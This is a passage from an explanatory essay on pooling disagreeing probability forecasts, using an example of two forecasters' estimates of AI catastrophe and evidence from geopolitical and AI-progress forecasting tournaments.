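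Suppose that one of the two forecasts is the probability the evidence supports. Keeping 20% is then better than moving to 10.5% only if Ana is more than 75% confident that her forecast is the right one. If she is 60% confident, her best forecast is 12.4%, and 10.5% is still better than 20% (own arithmetic). So even given the identity, Ana has to decide how likely she is to be a better judge than Ben, and if she uses her disputed analysis to decide, she is back to arguing about the independence principle.

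She might look for evidence in how well each of them explains their forecast. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score more than 55,000 explanations from a geopolitical forecasting tournament for 60 patterns, such as using base rates or oversimplifying. The combined score correlated at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season, but at only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, where it accounted for under 4% of the variation (own arithmetic). It was better at identifying poor forecasters than at identifying the best.

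Human ratings of the same tournament's explanations were less closely related to accuracy. Raters strongly favored longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. So Ana's impression that she argues better than Ben is a weak reason to be 75% confident that her forecast is the right one.

### How have pooled forecasts done?

The identity guarantees the pooled forecast an advantage over the average forecaster, but that advantage may be tiny and the pooled forecast may still be bad. Most of the practical evidence comes from geopolitics. The Good Judgment Project won a tournament on political, economic and security questions that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran between 2011 and 2015. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes the project's claim that its superforecasters' median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other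 research team's.

Pooling explains only part of Good Judgment's success. The project also selected its forecasters, trained them and put them in teams. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* adds that the scoring rule rewarded forecasters for reporting more extreme probabilities than they believed. It raises the possibility that this gave the project an unfair advantage of 10% to 20%, which wouldn't have been enough to change the winner.

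Other researchers have used tournament data to compare pooling with alternatives. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) reports that averaging log-odds and rescaling the result significantly outperformed other methods in a large geopolitical forecasting contest. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, found that a pooled forecast corrected for systematic over- or underconfidence was better than several more elaborate statistical models at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't.

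The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a closer test, because some of its questions were about AI. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median forecast was more accurate than individual participants by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median also beat a forecast of no change, but it didn't beat an extrapolation of current trends.

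Pooling forecasts helped very little when everyone was wrong in the same direction. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The average forecast, about 5.5%, has a squared error of 0.894, only 0.001 lower than the average of the two groups' squared errors (own arithmetic).

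A survey about AI progress in 2025 had mixed results too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, with what happened by the end of the year:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
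| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on the first two tests, but for revenue it was only about half the actual figure. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold.

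Some individuals did well by departing from the crowd. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three AI Futures Project staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, but they expected too much progress on other tests. It would have been hard to tell beforehand when to trust them over the median. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well overall as those who expected it later, so the better forecasters couldn't have been picked out by that belief either.

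An earlier experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt also gave mixed support for crowd forecasts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself made the best-calibrated forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters at another company, Hypermind, underestimated progress by the widest margins.

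Experiments with language models show more clearly when pooling fails. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so adding another similar model to a pool improves it little. The average of the forecasts from Ramdowar's seven AI advisors missed asset returns by 15.15 percentage points, compared with 15.68 for the typical advisor and 15.08 for the best. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that in a tournament on new ventures, pooling rarely beat the best evaluator and often did worse when the pool included weak ones. In the last two studies, though, the researchers knew which was best only after they had the results.

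More disagreement doesn't by itself make an average more accurate, as *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out. Suppose a third forecaster joins Ana and Ben and gives a catastrophe a 90% chance. The variance between the forecasts rises from 0.009 to about 0.146, but their average also rises, to 37%. If no catastrophe occurs, the average will have a squared error of 0.137 instead of 0.011 (own arithmetic).

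### Can anyone check a forecast for 2100?

Tournaments can measure the benefit of pooling because errors add up over many questions. Ana and Ben, however, are forecasting a single event. Even if the evidence supports exactly 20%, there is an 80% chance that no catastrophe will happen and Ben will score better.

With 20 similar and independent questions, it would be fairly easy to tell 20% from 1%. If each event had a 20% chance of happening, the chance that none happened would be only about 1%, compared with 82% if each had a 1% chance. Telling Ana's 13.7% from 10.5% would take more than 400 such questions (own arithmetic). So even under ideal conditions, forecasting records would hardly ever show whether she was right to adjust for her doubts about conciliationism.

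Researchers can't check forecasts of AI catastrophe against many independent cases, so they look for substitutes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that tournaments are badly suited to such risks because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Later results support them. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk. The next set of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

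*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that the forecasters who do best can get more weight. It acknowledges that extending this to questions decades away is an unsolved problem. Pooling forecasts has a good general record, but if Ana averages with Ben for that reason, she has to assume that their errors about 2100 are not mostly shared.

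### A pooled number, a range or two numbers?

Ana could publish the pooled forecast alone, the whole range, or the pooled forecast together with her independent impression. Suppose a reader must decide whether to spend 50 units on the safety measure from the earlier example, which would prevent a loss of 1,000 units.

| Ana's report | Is the measure worth buying? | Can the reader see the disagreement? | Can others combine it with new forecasts? |
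|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | Yes | No | Not without counting Ben's opinion again |
| 1% to 20% | The range doesn't settle it | Yes | Only by choosing a number from it |
| 20% on her own reading, 10.5% after weighing Ben's 1% | Yes, using the 10.5% | Yes | Yes, using the 20% |

The single pooled number is enough for a reader who must decide at once, but it is less useful to one who could first pay for research. Suppose a study could reveal whether 20% or 1% was the right estimate, and the reader considers these equally likely. If the study supported 1%, she would skip the measure and save 40 units overall, because the expected loss would be only 10. An even chance of saving 40 makes the study worth up to 20 units to her (own arithmetic). But a reader who sees only "10.5%" won't know there is a dispute to study.

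The range shows that there is a dispute but not how likely either end is, so the reader can't work out what the study is worth. A range of probabilities is also harder to check than a range for something measurable, because no later measurement will reveal whether the right probability of a catastrophe was between 1% and 20%. In the 2025 survey, by contrast, forecasters could give ranges that they were 80% sure contained the later result. Epoch AI found that 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench contained the actual result but only 58% of those for revenue did, so forecasters had been too confident about revenue.

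If Ana gives two numbers, readers can pick whichever suits them. She can reduce that risk by saying that 10.5% is the one to act on, and that she reached it by weighting one peer's forecast equally with her own. If she doesn't explain how she combined the forecasts, readers can't tell whether 10.5% reflects one skeptic at 1% or a dozen people closer to her own view.

Ana doesn't have to defend conciliationism to publish her report. Weatherson and Dixon both suggest that someone who applies conciliationism to itself can't be confident enough to assert it, but Ana doesn't assert it in her report, which gives two forecasts and a method.

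A reader who doubts the method can also adjust the forecast herself. If she gives conciliationism two-thirds of her credence and accepts the mixing rule, she can turn Ana's two numbers into 13.7%. This adjustment would change her decision only if the measure cost between 105 and about 137 units. Replacing the linear pool with the geometric pool would change her decision if the cost were between about 48 and 105 (own arithmetic), so it is more important for Ana to say which pool she used than how confident she is in conciliationism.
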